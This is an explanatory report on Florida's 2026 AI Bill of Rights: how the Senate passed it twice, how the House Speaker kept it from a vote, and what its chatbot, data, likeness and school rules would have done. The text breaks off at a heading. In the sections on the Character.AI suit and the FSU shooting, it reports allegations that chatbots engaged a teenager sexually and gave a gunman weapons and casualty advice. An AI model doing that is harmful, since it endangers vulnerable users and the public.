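# How the Florida House Blocked the AI Bill of Rights Backed by Governor DeSantis

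## How the bill passed the Senate twice and died in the House

In 2026 the Florida Senate twice passed the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, by 35 votes to 2 in March and 37 to 1 in April. Governor Ron DeSantis had asked for the bill, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, a fellow Republican, declined to bring it up, and the House never voted on it.

The bill ranged from government contracts to AI in classrooms. One of its main provisions would have required a parent's consent before a child could hold an account with a companion chatbot. The bill defined such a chatbot as a conversational AI system that can meet a user's social needs by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. Perez consistently objected that AI policy belongs to the federal government. His argument is close to the legal doctrine of preemption, under which federal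 law displaces state law. In December 2025 President Donald Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, though WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) notes that the order did not itself preempt any.

### Who decides what the House votes on

A bill must pass Florida's 40-member Senate and 120-member House in identical form before it goes to the governor. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the bill did not fail because of a partisan split between the chambers. Ballotpedia's *Florida House of Representatives* counted 84 Republicans and 33 Democrats in the House in January 2026, with three seats vacant.

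Each chamber's presiding officer has a lot of control over what its members vote on. In the House, this is the Speaker, whom the members elect for a two-year term. Under the rules that the Florida House of Representatives (2022) adopted for 2022–2024, the Speaker chooses which committees must consider a bill and in what order. He also appoints the committee chairs, who set the agendas, and can remove them at will. A bill gets no hearing if the Speaker doesn't refer it to a committee or if the chair leaves it off the agenda.

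A political scientist at the University of Central Florida told WFSU, for its *Florida Legislature 101* (2025), that leaders who dislike a bill can decide not to schedule it. A bill can therefore die in the Florida House without any member voting against it. Ed Benton of the University of South Florida went further in WUSF's *You asked, we answered* (2025), saying that the Speaker and the Senate President have "absolute authority" over which bills come off the calendar on a given day.

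The Legislature meets every year in a regular session of up to 60 days, which in 2026 ran from January 13 to March 13. It can also meet in a special session, a shorter sitting for stated purposes. The Florida Senate's *Glossary* puts the limit at 20 consecutive days unless three-fifths of each house vote for more. The governor summons a special session by a proclamation called "the call", which restricts what lawmakers may take up but does not oblige either chamber to vote on anything. To take up other matters, lawmakers need a further communication from the governor or the consent of two-thirds of the membership of each house.

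### The regular session

DeSantis announced in December 2025 that the state would work with the Legislature on an AI Bill of Rights, as Michael Costeines of the Floridian reported in *'Political Shenanigans'* (2026). Republican Senator Tom Leek filed it as SB 482 on December 22, according to the Florida Senate's official bill history, *CS/SB 482* (2025).

The bill had to clear two Senate committees. The Commerce and Tourism Committee approved it 10–0 on January 21. The Appropriations Committee replaced it with a committee substitute, Florida's term for a new text under the same bill number, and approved that 18–0 on February 18. The bill reached the Senate's list for floor debate on February 25, but senators postponed it for a week.

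A House version existed too. Florida lawmakers often file the same proposal in both chambers so that committees on each side can work on it at once, and on January 9 Representative Alex Rizo, a Republican, filed HB 1395. The Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026), that bill's official history, marks it as identical to SB 482 as Leek had filed it, which in Senate usage means word for word apart from the title. On January 15 it went to four committees:

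- the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee
- the Civil Justice & Claims Subcommittee
- the State Affairs Committee
- the Commerce Committee

HB 1395 was assigned four committee stops in the House, compared with two for SB 482 in the Senate. The higher number might be a sign of how House leadership felt about the bill, but it made little difference because HB 1395 stalled at the first stop and no committee heard it.

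The full Senate took up SB 482 on March 4, adopted two amendments, and passed the bill 35–2 the same day. Two Republicans, Erin Grall of Vero Beach and Don Gaetz of Crestview, voted against it, Liv Caputo (2026) reported in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*. Leek told the chamber there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that a user believes is real.

By then Perez had made the outcome fairly plain. He told reporters that day that bills yet to move in the House were "not going to be brought up at this time". He was answering a question about a different DeSantis priority, a bill to widen exemptions from school vaccine requirements, but Caputo noted that the answer applied to every bill stuck in the House. Perez then said that the House agreed with the White House on AI. Nine days of the session remained, which would have been enough time for a Speaker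 who wanted the bill to at least refer it to a committee.

SB 482 reached the House on March 5, and its official history for that day reads "In Messages". The next entry, for March 13, reads "Died in Messages". When one chamber passes a bill, it sends the bill to the other with a document, called a message, stating what it has done. The Florida Senate's *FAQ* defines "in messages" as the location of a bill that one chamber has passed and that is on its way to the other, or already there, for consideration. The history of SB 482 shows no House committee referral, hearing or vote in the eight days between the two entries, and the bill expired when the regular session ended.

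The House and Senate did pass one measure connected with AI that session. According to WGCU, it requires, in part, that companies building very large data centers pay for their own electric and water utilities.

At a press conference in Jacksonville on the session's last day, DeSantis criticized the House for not considering the AI bill or the vaccine bill. "It's not going to be the last word on it," he said, according to Around Osceola's *Redistricting session delayed as DeSantis adds AI, vaccines to agenda* (2026).

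### The governor widens the call

On January 7, DeSantis had already called lawmakers back for a special session from April 20 to 24 to redraw the state's congressional districts. His proclamation made redistricting the session's "sole and exclusive purpose", so lawmakers could have introduced an AI bill only with the consent of two-thirds of each house or a further communication from him.

On April 15, DeSantis amended the proclamation, moved the session to April 28 through May 1, and added two subjects. One was protecting Floridians from the dangers of AI, "including an AI Bill of Rights", and the other was "medical freedom", his name for the vaccine bill. The Miami Herald's *DeSantis delays redistricting special session, and adds AI and vaccine issues* observed that the change also left lawmakers one less day to deal with three subjects instead of one.

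Both chambers responded the same day. Senate President Ben Albritton told his members in a memo, *Special Session Update and Planning* (2026), that Jason Brodeur, the Senate's second-ranking officer, would file legislation identical to SB 482. Perez said in a statement that he looked forward to seeing the governor's map, but that the other issues "will be evaluated once we have seen the draft legislation", according to the version published by Around Osceola.

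On Friday, April 24, Brodeur filed the bill again as SB 2-D, along with SB 4-D, a companion bill on public records. In *Update Regarding Special Session D Legislation*, Albritton (2026) told senators that day that both were available on the Senate's website and that SB 2-D was identical to the bill they had passed on March 4. He added that the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders had agreed to pass both on Tuesday. House members could have read the text that Friday, four days before the session opened, and substantially the same text seven weeks earlier.

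### April 28 and 29

By the time the Senate met at noon, the House had already decided not to consider the AI bill or the vaccine bill. Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026), which reports the decision, is time-stamped 10:38 a.m. Florida time.

Perez had announced the decision from the floor within minutes of opening the session. He acknowledged that the call contained other issues but said the House would not take them up because, as Costeines quotes him, "there were no bills filed on these policies" before the session began. The House would vote on the map the next day, and then members could go home.

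Taken literally, the statement was wrong, because bills on AI and vaccines had been on file since April 24. There was no House bill on either subject, which must be what Perez meant. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026) added "in the House" in brackets at the end of his sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won’t Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026) repeated the reason without that qualifier, so its readers could easily conclude that nobody had written an AI bill.

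*Florida 2026 4th Special Session All Bills* (2026), from the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, lists only two House bills for the session: the congressional map and a proposed constitutional amendment on redistricting. Rizo, who had filed the House version of the AI bill in January, did not file it again.

It is much less clear that the lack of a House bill prevented anything. The House's 2022 rules let the Speaker refer any bill, "whether House or Senate", to a committee or straight to the House's calendar, and a Senate bill was due to arrive within hours. On the redistricting map, the Senate set aside its own bill, SB 8-D, on April 29 and passed the House's HB 1-D instead. Those bills matched, which makes a swap easier, but Florida's chambers pass each other's bills all the time, and have to if anything is to become law.

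Perez's remarks later that morning also suggest that the missing House bills were more a result of the leadership's position than a cause of it. According to WGCU, he told reporters that the House had been "fairly clear on our position" and that he felt confident in its decision not to move on either issue. He then gave his federal argument. No one has shown, however, that Perez told members not to file.

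DeSantis replied on social media that voters had elected Republicans to protect them from "the Big Tech cartel" and "the medical industrial complex", yet not one Republican in the House "could even be bothered to file a bill". He called it "typical political shenanigans". He and Perez agreed that no House member had filed a bill. Perez gave this as the reason the House could not proceed, while DeSantis took it as evidence that the House had never meant to. In another post, the governor said it would be interesting to watch House Republicans "campaign as Big Tech enthusiasts".

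The Senate convened at noon and passed the AI bill anyway. The Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026) for April 28 records a 25-minute sitting in which senators also heard a prayer, watched Florida's chief justice swear in a new colleague and listened to the governor's proclamation. A Florida bill ordinarily needs three readings on three separate days in each chamber, but two-thirds of the members present can waive that rule. Senator Kathleen Passidomo, who chaired the Rules Committee, moved to withdraw SB 2-D from her committee and take it up at once. The Senate agreed by unanimous consent, so even the bill's one opponent did not object to taking it up immediately.

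"Artificial intelligence may be new, but this bill is not," Brodeur told the chamber, as Costeines (2026) reported in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*. He said it was the same bill senators had voted for the month before. It passed 37–1, a larger majority than in March. Grall again opposed it, arguing that it did too little for parents and consumers. Gaetz, the other opponent in March, voted yes. Leek, who had sponsored the bill in the regular session, was absent.

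The Senate then passed SB 4-D, 33–4. It was a linked bill that would take effect only if the main bill passed. It would have kept confidential some information that the attorney general's Department of Legal Affairs gathered while investigating violations of the main bill. Florida's constitution requires a two-thirds vote for such an exemption from the state's public-records law. SB 4-D easily exceeded that threshold but drew more opposition than SB 2-D. Gaetz and Grall voted no, as did Ileana Garcia, a Republican, and Lori Berman, the Democratic leader who had agreed to bring both bills to the floor.

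After the House refused both of the governor's requests, the Senate postponed the vaccine bill, which it had passed in March by only 23–15, but went ahead with the vote on the AI bill. It could have postponed the AI bill for the same reason, since by noon the bill had no practical chance of becoming law. The decision to vote anyway suggests that senators had settled views on the subject, or at least that voting yes carried little risk by then.

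The Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026), the bill's official history, shows that the bill reached the House on April 28. This time the House referred it to a committee the same day, the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, where HB 1395 had stalled over the winter. SB 2-D had to clear one committee instead of four, but the Speaker had already told members that they would be going home the next afternoon. The history lists no hearing or vote before the bill died in the subcommittee on April 29.

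The House spent that Wednesday on the map and passed it 83–28, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Legislature Backs DeSantis Bid to Redraw Districts* (2026). The Senate followed, 21–17, and adjourned *sine die*, ending the session for good, at 3:04 p.m., as the Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026) for April 29 records. The governor's call allowed lawmakers to stay until 11:59 p.m. on Friday, but they left more than two days early, having passed one of the three things he had asked for.

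## What the bill would have required

The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights was named for a list of twelve rights that would not have changed anyone's legal position. The provisions with legal effect were in other sections of the 33-page bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), which senators passed on March 4. Senate leaders presented SB 2-D as the same bill. Its official title, which the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) reproduces, supports this because it lists the provisions in order and matches the title of the March text.

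### Twelve rights, none of them new

Under the list, Florida residents had the right to:

- use AI, within the law, to improve their own lives and other people's
- supervise and limit their minor children's use of AI
- know whether they are communicating with a human or with an AI system
- know whether AI companies are collecting their personal or biometric data, and expect those companies to protect and deidentify it as the law requires
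- sue people who use AI to exploit someone's name or likeness commercially without consent
- have the law's protection against crimes such as fraud and stalking, whether or not the offender used AI
- have the same protection against crimes that involve altering images to make sexual images or child pornography
- know whether anyone used AI to create a political advertisement
- sue people who use AI to defame them
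- prevent a companion chatbot from playing a copyrighted character without the owner's written consent
- prevent a companion chatbot from playing a living person without that person's written consent
- prevent generative AI from using a copyrighted character without the owner's written consent

The subsection after the list of rights removes most of their effect. Residents could exercise the rights "in accordance with existing law", and the section "may not be construed as creating new or independent rights or entitlements".

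Florida has had a law on AI in political ads since 2024. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) for SB 2-D, it requires a disclaimer only when AI-made content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened and its creator meant to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. The bill's list of rights included one that covered any political ad made even partly with AI. But because the list created nothing new, a voter who saw a campaign ad with an AI-drawn background would still have had no right to a disclaimer.

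Some of the listed rights had an enforceable rule elsewhere in the bill, including the ones on parental supervision, disclosure by bots and AI-made likenesses. Others had no such rule, as no section required AI companies to tell people they were collecting data or chatbot companies to keep copyrighted characters off their services. MultiState's *Inside Florida's “AI Bill of Rights”* gave a similar reading of an early version, describing its rules on chatbots, consumer privacy and digitally created content as "the meat of the legislation".

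### Which chatbots counted as companions

The bill's strictest rules would have applied to companion chatbots. Its definition required a system to have three abilities: remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. The definition joined these with "and", so a chatbot that could not ask unprompted emotional questions would apparently have been exempt from these rules. Because the definition depended on what a system could do, a company could not have avoided the rules simply by marketing its product as something other than a companion.

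The text leaves it unclear whether a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT would have counted. An assistant that remembers its users and chats with them about their lives comes close, but its maker could argue that it does not bring up feelings unprompted.

The definition had four exclusions. The first was for chatbots that companies used only for customer service, internal operations and analysis, or purposes such as research and technical assistance. The second was for chatbots inside a video game or theme park, if they discussed only the game or park and avoided mental health, self-harm and sexual material. (Under existing Florida law, a theme park must have at least 25 acres and a million visitors a year.) The third was for stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustained a relationship with the user nor produced responses likely to stir emotion. The last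 was for AI teaching tools, which had their own rules.

### Children's accounts

The bill would have barred companion chatbot platforms from letting anyone aged 17 or under open or keep an account without a parent or guardian's consent. The rule would also have covered children who never registered, if the platform recognized them by a unique identifier. It would have applied when the platform knew or had reason to believe that the user lived in Florida.

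The bill set no method for checking a user's age or for confirming that the adult who consented was the child's parent. The Department of Legal Affairs might have filled those gaps, since the bill let it write rules.

Once a parent consented, the platform had to let that parent:

- receive copies of all the child's conversations with the chatbot, past and present
- limit the child's daily time with it
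- limit the days and hours of use
- block the child's contact with other account holders on the platform
- receive timely alerts if the child told the chatbot of a wish or intent to harm themselves or anyone else

The bill would have required platforms to offer these controls and let parents decide whether to use them. Parents would have had the same right to copies of a child's conversations whether the child was eight or 17.

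The bill would also have required platforms to tell every minor with an account that they were interacting with AI. Platforms would have had to show a clear reminder that the chatbot was not human and that the child should take a break, both at the start of each interaction and at least once an hour after that. (California's similar law sets the interval at three hours.) They would also have had to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing material harmful to minors or encouraging the child to do what such material depicts.

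That last duty covered only "material harmful to minors," a term from a 2024 Florida statute on age checks for online pornography. It means material that appeals to prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value for minors. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to stop eating would not have breached the duty. The bill's only specific protection against self-harm was the alert to parents, which only a parent who had consented to the account could receive.

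The bill also required platforms to terminate any account they treated as a minor's when targeting content or advertising, unless a parent had consented to the account. The account holder would have had 90 days to dispute the termination before it took effect. Platforms would have had five business days to close an account at the child's request, and ten at the request of the consenting parent. In all these cases, the platform would have had to permanently delete the child's personal information unless another law required keeping it.

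The bill would have barred minors from holding an account without consent, but a platform that discovered such an account would have had to wait 90 days before termination took effect. The text leaves unclear whether the child could keep chatting during that period.

Most of these requirements were already in Florida's 2024 social media law, which has the same 90-day, five-day and ten-day limits and the same duty to delete data, according to the Florida Senate's staff analysis. A federal appeals court was still considering a challenge to that law in April 2026. But the social media law bars children under 14 from holding accounts and requires a parent's consent only at 14 and 15. Under the AI bill, a 16-year-old, who can join a social network without a parent's consent, would have needed it to open an account with a companion chatbot.

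### Bots, data and likenesses

Adults would have noticed the bill mainly through its rule on bots. Anyone who made a bot available to people in Florida would have had to notify users that they were not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least once an hour during it. On a device with a screen, a pop-up or other prominent notice would have been enough. On a device without a screen, the operator would have had to inform the user some other way.

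The bill defined a bot as an automated online application whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. The definition did not mention AI, so a simple scripted program could qualify. The four exclusions from the companion chatbot rules did not apply to the notice requirement, so a bank's customer-service chatbot would have needed the notice but not parental consent. The only exemption was for bots used solely by employees inside a business for its internal operations.

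The data rule was short and very broad. An "artificial intelligence technology company" could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless it had deidentified the data, meaning that nobody could reasonably link it to a particular person or device. The one exception was for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes. A company holding deidentified data also had to:

- take reasonable measures to keep anyone from connecting it to a user
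- refrain from reidentifying it, except to test its own safeguards
- bind anyone who received it, by contract, to the same rules
- have processes to prevent accidental release

These duties closely follow the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a 2023 privacy law, but that law covers only certain companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The AI bill set no minimum size. It defined an AI technology company to include any organization that "implements artificial intelligence technology", which could describe a supermarket chain with an AI feature in its shopping app. On its face, the ban also had no exception for a user who agreed to the disclosure or for a company that passed customer details to a contractor.

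The bill added less on likenesses, because Florida already forbids the commercial use of a person's name, photograph or other likeness without express consent. The bill repeated the prohibition for likenesses made with generative AI and added the word "image" throughout. Since "other likeness" is already broad, these changes were probably meant to remove doubt about whether the law covers synthetic pictures.

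Consent could be written or oral. It could come from the person depicted or from someone authorized in writing to license the likeness. If the person had died without naming anyone, a surviving spouse or child could consent. News reports could use AI-made likenesses without consent if they clearly acknowledged doubt about whether the material was authentic. As under current law, nobody could sue over a use that occurred more than 40 years after the person's death.

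### State contracts and schools

In 2023, Florida barred state and local government bodies from giving certain foreign-linked companies contracts that would give them access to people's personal identifying information. The law covers companies that the government of a "foreign country of concern" owns or controls, and companies organized or headquartered in one. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and Syria.

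The bill would have extended this to all AI products, including those that didn't involve personal data and those that were only one part or option of a larger purchase. From July 1, 2026, a company bidding to supply AI would also have had to provide an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that it had no such ties.

The rule on renewals was broader. It barred government bodies from extending or renewing "a contract" with such a company, without limiting the ban to AI contracts. A county that bought office furniture from a Chinese state-owned firm could have been unable to renew the contract. The staff analysis describes the provision as covering only AI contracts, which is probably what senators intended.

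The bill would have regulated AI instructional tools in public and private schools. It defined these as applications for teaching, tutoring, practice or feedback that are not designed, marketed or configured to act as a student's friend. Schools could not have given students access to them before grade 6, except for use that school staff direct and supervise, for translation and similar help for students learning English, and for help that a student with a documented disability needs. Because of the exception for supervised use, the restriction would have applied mostly to tools that young children use alone. A third-grade class, for example, could still have worked through an AI math program with its teacher.

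The bill would have required schools, at any grade, to notify a parent before a student under 18 received login details. The notice would have identified the tool, its purpose and how students would use it. Parents could have opted out, and a public school would then have had to offer another activity that met a comparable requirement, without penalizing the student. The bill would also have let parents inspect activity on the account through a read-only login or by written request, which the tool's operator would have had to answer within 30 days. It would not have required schools to create transcripts that they would not otherwise keep.

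### Who could sue, and for how much

The bill would have enforced its rules on children's accounts, bots and data through the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law, which bans deceptive and unfair business conduct. The Department of Legal Affairs and local state attorneys can normally sue under the act, as can consumers in some circumstances. The usual civil penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

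The bill would have let only the department bring these cases under the act. The department could have sought up to $50,000 per violation plus attorney fees and costs, in addition to the act's other remedies, such as injunctions. In cases involving bots or data, the bill would also have removed the act's exemptions, which can shield businesses such as banks and insurers.

| Rules | Who could sue | Must the breach be knowing or reckless? | Maximum sums |
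|---|---|---|---|
| Children's companion chatbot accounts | The department; also a minor account holder, for damages | Yes | $50,000 per violation; $10,000 in damages to a minor; possible punitive damages |
| "Not human" notices for bots | The department | No | $50,000 per violation |
| Sale or disclosure of personal data | The department | No | $50,000 per violation |
| AI-made likenesses | The person depicted, or someone with the right to license the likeness or give consent | No | Damages, including a reasonable royalty and punitive damages; up to $1,000 more per transaction for a servicemember's likeness |

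A platform that broke the rules on children's accounts through an honest mistake would therefore have faced no penalty, but a retailer could have been penalized if a software fault made its chatbot skip an hourly notice. This seems backwards if the bill was meant to be toughest where children were at risk. The bill did not define "knowing" or "reckless".

The bill would have allowed uncapped punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the loss it caused, if a platform's failure was part of a "consistent pattern" of knowing or reckless conduct. A minor's own suit would have had to begin within a year of when the complainant knew, or should have known, of the violation. The department could also have issued subpoenas, and anyone who evaded one or destroyed evidence would have faced a penalty of up to $5,000 a week.

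Before suing, the department could give a company 45 days to correct an alleged violation. In deciding whether to do so, it could consider the number and frequency of violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and the safety of people and property. If the company corrected the violation to the department's satisfaction, the department could not sue over it, but could warn the company in writing that it would not get a second chance.

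The 45-day cure period would not have been available to a platform that willfully or knowingly disregarded an account holder's age. Under the consent rule, the department could have won a penalty only for a knowing or reckless breach. A platform that knew it was signing up a child without consent would usually have lost the chance to cure, so the cure period would have helped mainly platforms that had been reckless.

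This scheme did not cover the contract and school rules, and the bill created no new penalty for breaking either. The existing law on foreign-linked contractors already provides for civil penalties and up to five years' ineligibility for public contracts.

### One account in Tampa

Suppose the bill is in force in September 2026, and a 15-year-old in Tampa opens an account with a companion chatbot. She enters her real birth date and home city, and the platform lets her in without a parent's consent.

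The breach happens at sign-up. The platform has her age and a reason to believe she lives in Florida, so the department would have a good case that the platform acted knowingly. If she had claimed to be 21, the case would be much harder, because the department would need other evidence, such as an advertising system that had sorted her into a teenage audience, or conversations about tenth grade that the company had seen and ignored.

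The girl chats from 4:00 to 6:30 that afternoon. The platform must show her a reminder at the start and at least two more, around 5:00 and 6:00. It does not yet have to give her mother controls or alerts, because those are for a parent who has consented. If the girl writes that she wants to hurt herself, the bill does not require the platform to alert anyone.

Suppose her mother finds the account in October. The ten-day closure rule is for a "consenting" parent. The mother did not consent, so on a literal reading she cannot use it. Her daughter can have the account closed within five business days by asking. The mother can also complain to the department or to the platform, which could hardly claim afterward that it didn't know.

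The department notifies the company. Because the company had her birth date, officials would probably conclude that it had knowingly disregarded her age, and they could sue without first giving it 45 days to fix the violation. For this one account, the company faces a penalty of up to $50,000 to the state and, if someone sues on the girl's behalf, up to $10,000 in damages to her, plus legal fees.

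Now suppose that the platform has 200 such accounts:

- civil penalties: 200 × $50,000 = $10 million
- damages: 200 × $10,000 = $2 million
- total: $12 million, before legal fees and any punitive damages

At the trade-practices act's ordinary cap of $10,000, the civil penalties would come to $2 million instead of $10 million.

The $12 million total holds if a court counts one violation per account and imposes the maximum penalty for each, and if all 200 children sue and recover in full. The way violations are counted matters most, because the bill set a penalty "per violation" for chatbot platforms without defining the term, although it specified that each commercial transaction using a servicemember's likeness counts as a violation.

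If a court treated the platform's whole sign-up policy as a single violation, it could impose a penalty of only $50,000, and the total would fall to $2.05 million. If the court instead counted the missing consent and a missing break reminder separately, it would find 400 violations and could impose up to $20 million in penalties. Counting only missed reminders, at 30 per account, would produce 6,000 violations and a maximum of $300 million. A court would be unlikely to go that high, but the bill's text does not rule it out.

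If the department judged the platform merely reckless, granted it the 45 days to cure the violation and accepted its corrections, the platform would owe no civil penalties. The children could apparently still claim up to $2 million, because a successful cure stops only the department from suing.

### How the text changed

The version that Leek filed in December, the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), was shorter and in some ways stricter. It listed nine rights, leaving out the three on chatbot characters and copyright. It had no cure period and no rules for schools, and its notice requirement covered even bots that a company's employees used internally. It also defined companion chatbots more broadly, as systems that could satisfy someone's social needs, for example by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. That definition was more likely to cover a general-purpose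 assistant with a friendly manner and a memory.

In February, the Appropriations Committee rewrote the bill as a committee substitute, the second text to bear the name, Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026). This version:

- added the three rights on characters and copyright
- narrowed the definition of a companion chatbot
- exempted theme-park chatbots and teaching tools from it
- introduced the 45-day cure period
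- created the school notice and the parental opt-out

The committee also replaced the definition of AI. The filed text defined it as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The substitute defined it as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The staff analysis of SB 2-D gives the new definition in its summary but the old one in another place, apparently by oversight.

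The committee's changes mostly favored companies, giving them a way to avoid penalties and a clearer idea of which products the rules covered. But the changes also imposed obligations on schools that were not in the filed bill.

Senators made two more changes on the floor on March 4, both proposed by Leek. The Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2026) to the data section added the exception for disclosures that federal law authorizes. Leek proposed the other change in response to Erin Grall, who wanted tougher rules for schools. Her proposal, also published as the Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2026), would have banned AI teaching tools before grade 6 with no exceptions. For older students, it would have required a parent's permission in advance, whereas the committee's text let parents opt out.

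Leek responded with the Florida Senate's *Senate Substitute for Amendment (562678)* (2026), which used Grall's grade 6 threshold but added the three exceptions and kept the opt-out. The Senate adopted his version instead of hers, and she voted against the bill.

The Florida Senate's history of SB 2-D lists no amendments in April. The bill that reached the House on April 28 would still have taken effect on July 1, giving companies and schools about nine weeks to comply.

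## The governor's and Senate's case for acting in Florida

DeSantis and the bill's Senate sponsors argued mainly that the problem was urgent, saying that chatbots were already hurting children and that Congress would not act soon. They saw protecting minors as a state's job, and Florida had already given parents legal authority that the bill could build on. If the state did nothing, they argued, the largest technology companies would decide for themselves how their products interacted with children.

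### Harm to children

DeSantis announced his proposal on December 4, 2025, together with a plan to restrict data centers. His stated aims were to protect Floridians' "privacy, security, and quality of life" (Florida Governor's Office, *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights*, 2025). At the news conference, he said that without safeguards AI could usher in "an age of darkness and deceit" (PYMNTS, *Florida Governor DeSantis Pitches AI Bill of Rights*, 2025). A mother whose child had died told the audience that "there was an empty chair at our Thanksgiving table" (Central Florida Public Media, 2025).

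DeSantis spoke about children again at a roundtable in Sarasota during the regular session, where he raised the use of chatbots to sexually groom teenagers. He also linked the subject to electricity prices, saying that few people want to pay more for power so that a chatbot can "try to corrupt some 13-year-old kid", as quoted in the News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*.

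Leek's argument was narrower and more specific about how the bill worked. In the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that companion chatbots mimic human behavior and can lead children or vulnerable adults to believe they are dealing with a person. He added that senators had heard "devastating testimony" from parents. He thought parental consent and regular reminders would do much to make the technology more transparent.

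Albritton also started from people's right to know whether they are talking to a person or a computer. As an example, he said it was unfair and immoral for a computer to advise someone who wants mental health treatment. DeSantis's December proposal included a ban on "licensed" therapy through AI, but the Senate's summary of the bill it passed in March mentions no such ban. Under that bill, a chatbot could have continued to give such advice as long as it kept telling the user that it was not human.

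### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

The best-known case of this kind comes from Florida. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Orlando sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters.

Garcia alleged that the company designed the app in a way that made children dependent on it, that its characters drew her son into sexual conversations, and that the app lacked adequate safeguards when he wrote about suicide. She also sued Google and the company's two founders. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

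In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

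No jury considered that question either. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in other states, but did not disclose the terms.

The case is a good example of what the Senate bill was meant to address. A 14-year-old would have needed a parent's consent to open the account. If Garcia had consented, she could have read the conversations, limited his hours and received an alert if he wrote about harming himself. The duty to take reasonable measures against sexual material would have covered another of her allegations. All of this assumes that the platform knew the user's age.

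### The Florida State University shooting

DeSantis relied more on a different case as the special session approached. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, with murder and attempted murder.

A year later, Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after records of Ikner's conversations with the chatbot were released. On April 21, 2026, he made the investigation criminal. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that Uthmeier, citing prosecutors' initial review of the logs, said Ikner had asked ChatGPT for advice before the shooting, including which gun and ammunition to use and when he would encounter more people on campus.

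Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* adds that ChatGPT explained how to operate two firearms and estimated how many deaths it would take to draw national media attention. The exchange continued until minutes before the first shots. According to the report, the chatbot did not seem to recognize the context of the questions.

"If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The investigation is meant to determine whether OpenAI is criminally responsible on that basis. Prosecutors subpoenaed:

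- the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026
- its policies on cooperating with police and reporting possible crimes, over the same period
- organization charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting
- everything it had published about the shooting

The list suggests that prosecutors want to know what OpenAI expected its staff to do about dangerous users, and who was responsible for it. They may still have trouble building a case, because Florida's standard jury instruction on aiding a crime requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. Answering questions without recognizing their purpose falls far short of that standard.

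OpenAI replied that the chatbot was "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026). In October, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private lawsuits over the shooting. The company argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Garcia's case did not settle whether a chatbot is a product, because Conway's ruling on Character.AI does not bind other judges. The widow of one victim has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

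By early December 2026, there were no reports that Florida had charged OpenAI. Ikner has not yet stood trial either, and his trial is now due in June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). The public knows about the logs from released records and officials' descriptions, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

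On April 22, the day after Uthmeier's announcement, DeSantis said in Jacksonville, "We see ChatGPT, what they did with this FSU shooting." He called the situation "totally out of control" and described the bill's rules as commonsense measures.

The bill, however, had very little to do with a case like this one. Ikner was an adult, so nobody would have had to consent to his account or receive alerts about it. ChatGPT also might not have counted as a companion chatbot. The bill had no rule against giving advice that could help someone commit violence, and no duty to warn the police. At most, Ikner would have seen an hourly notice that he was not talking to a human. The shooting is therefore a poor argument for this bill, though it may be a reason to regulate AI companies more strictly.

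### Why Florida should not wait

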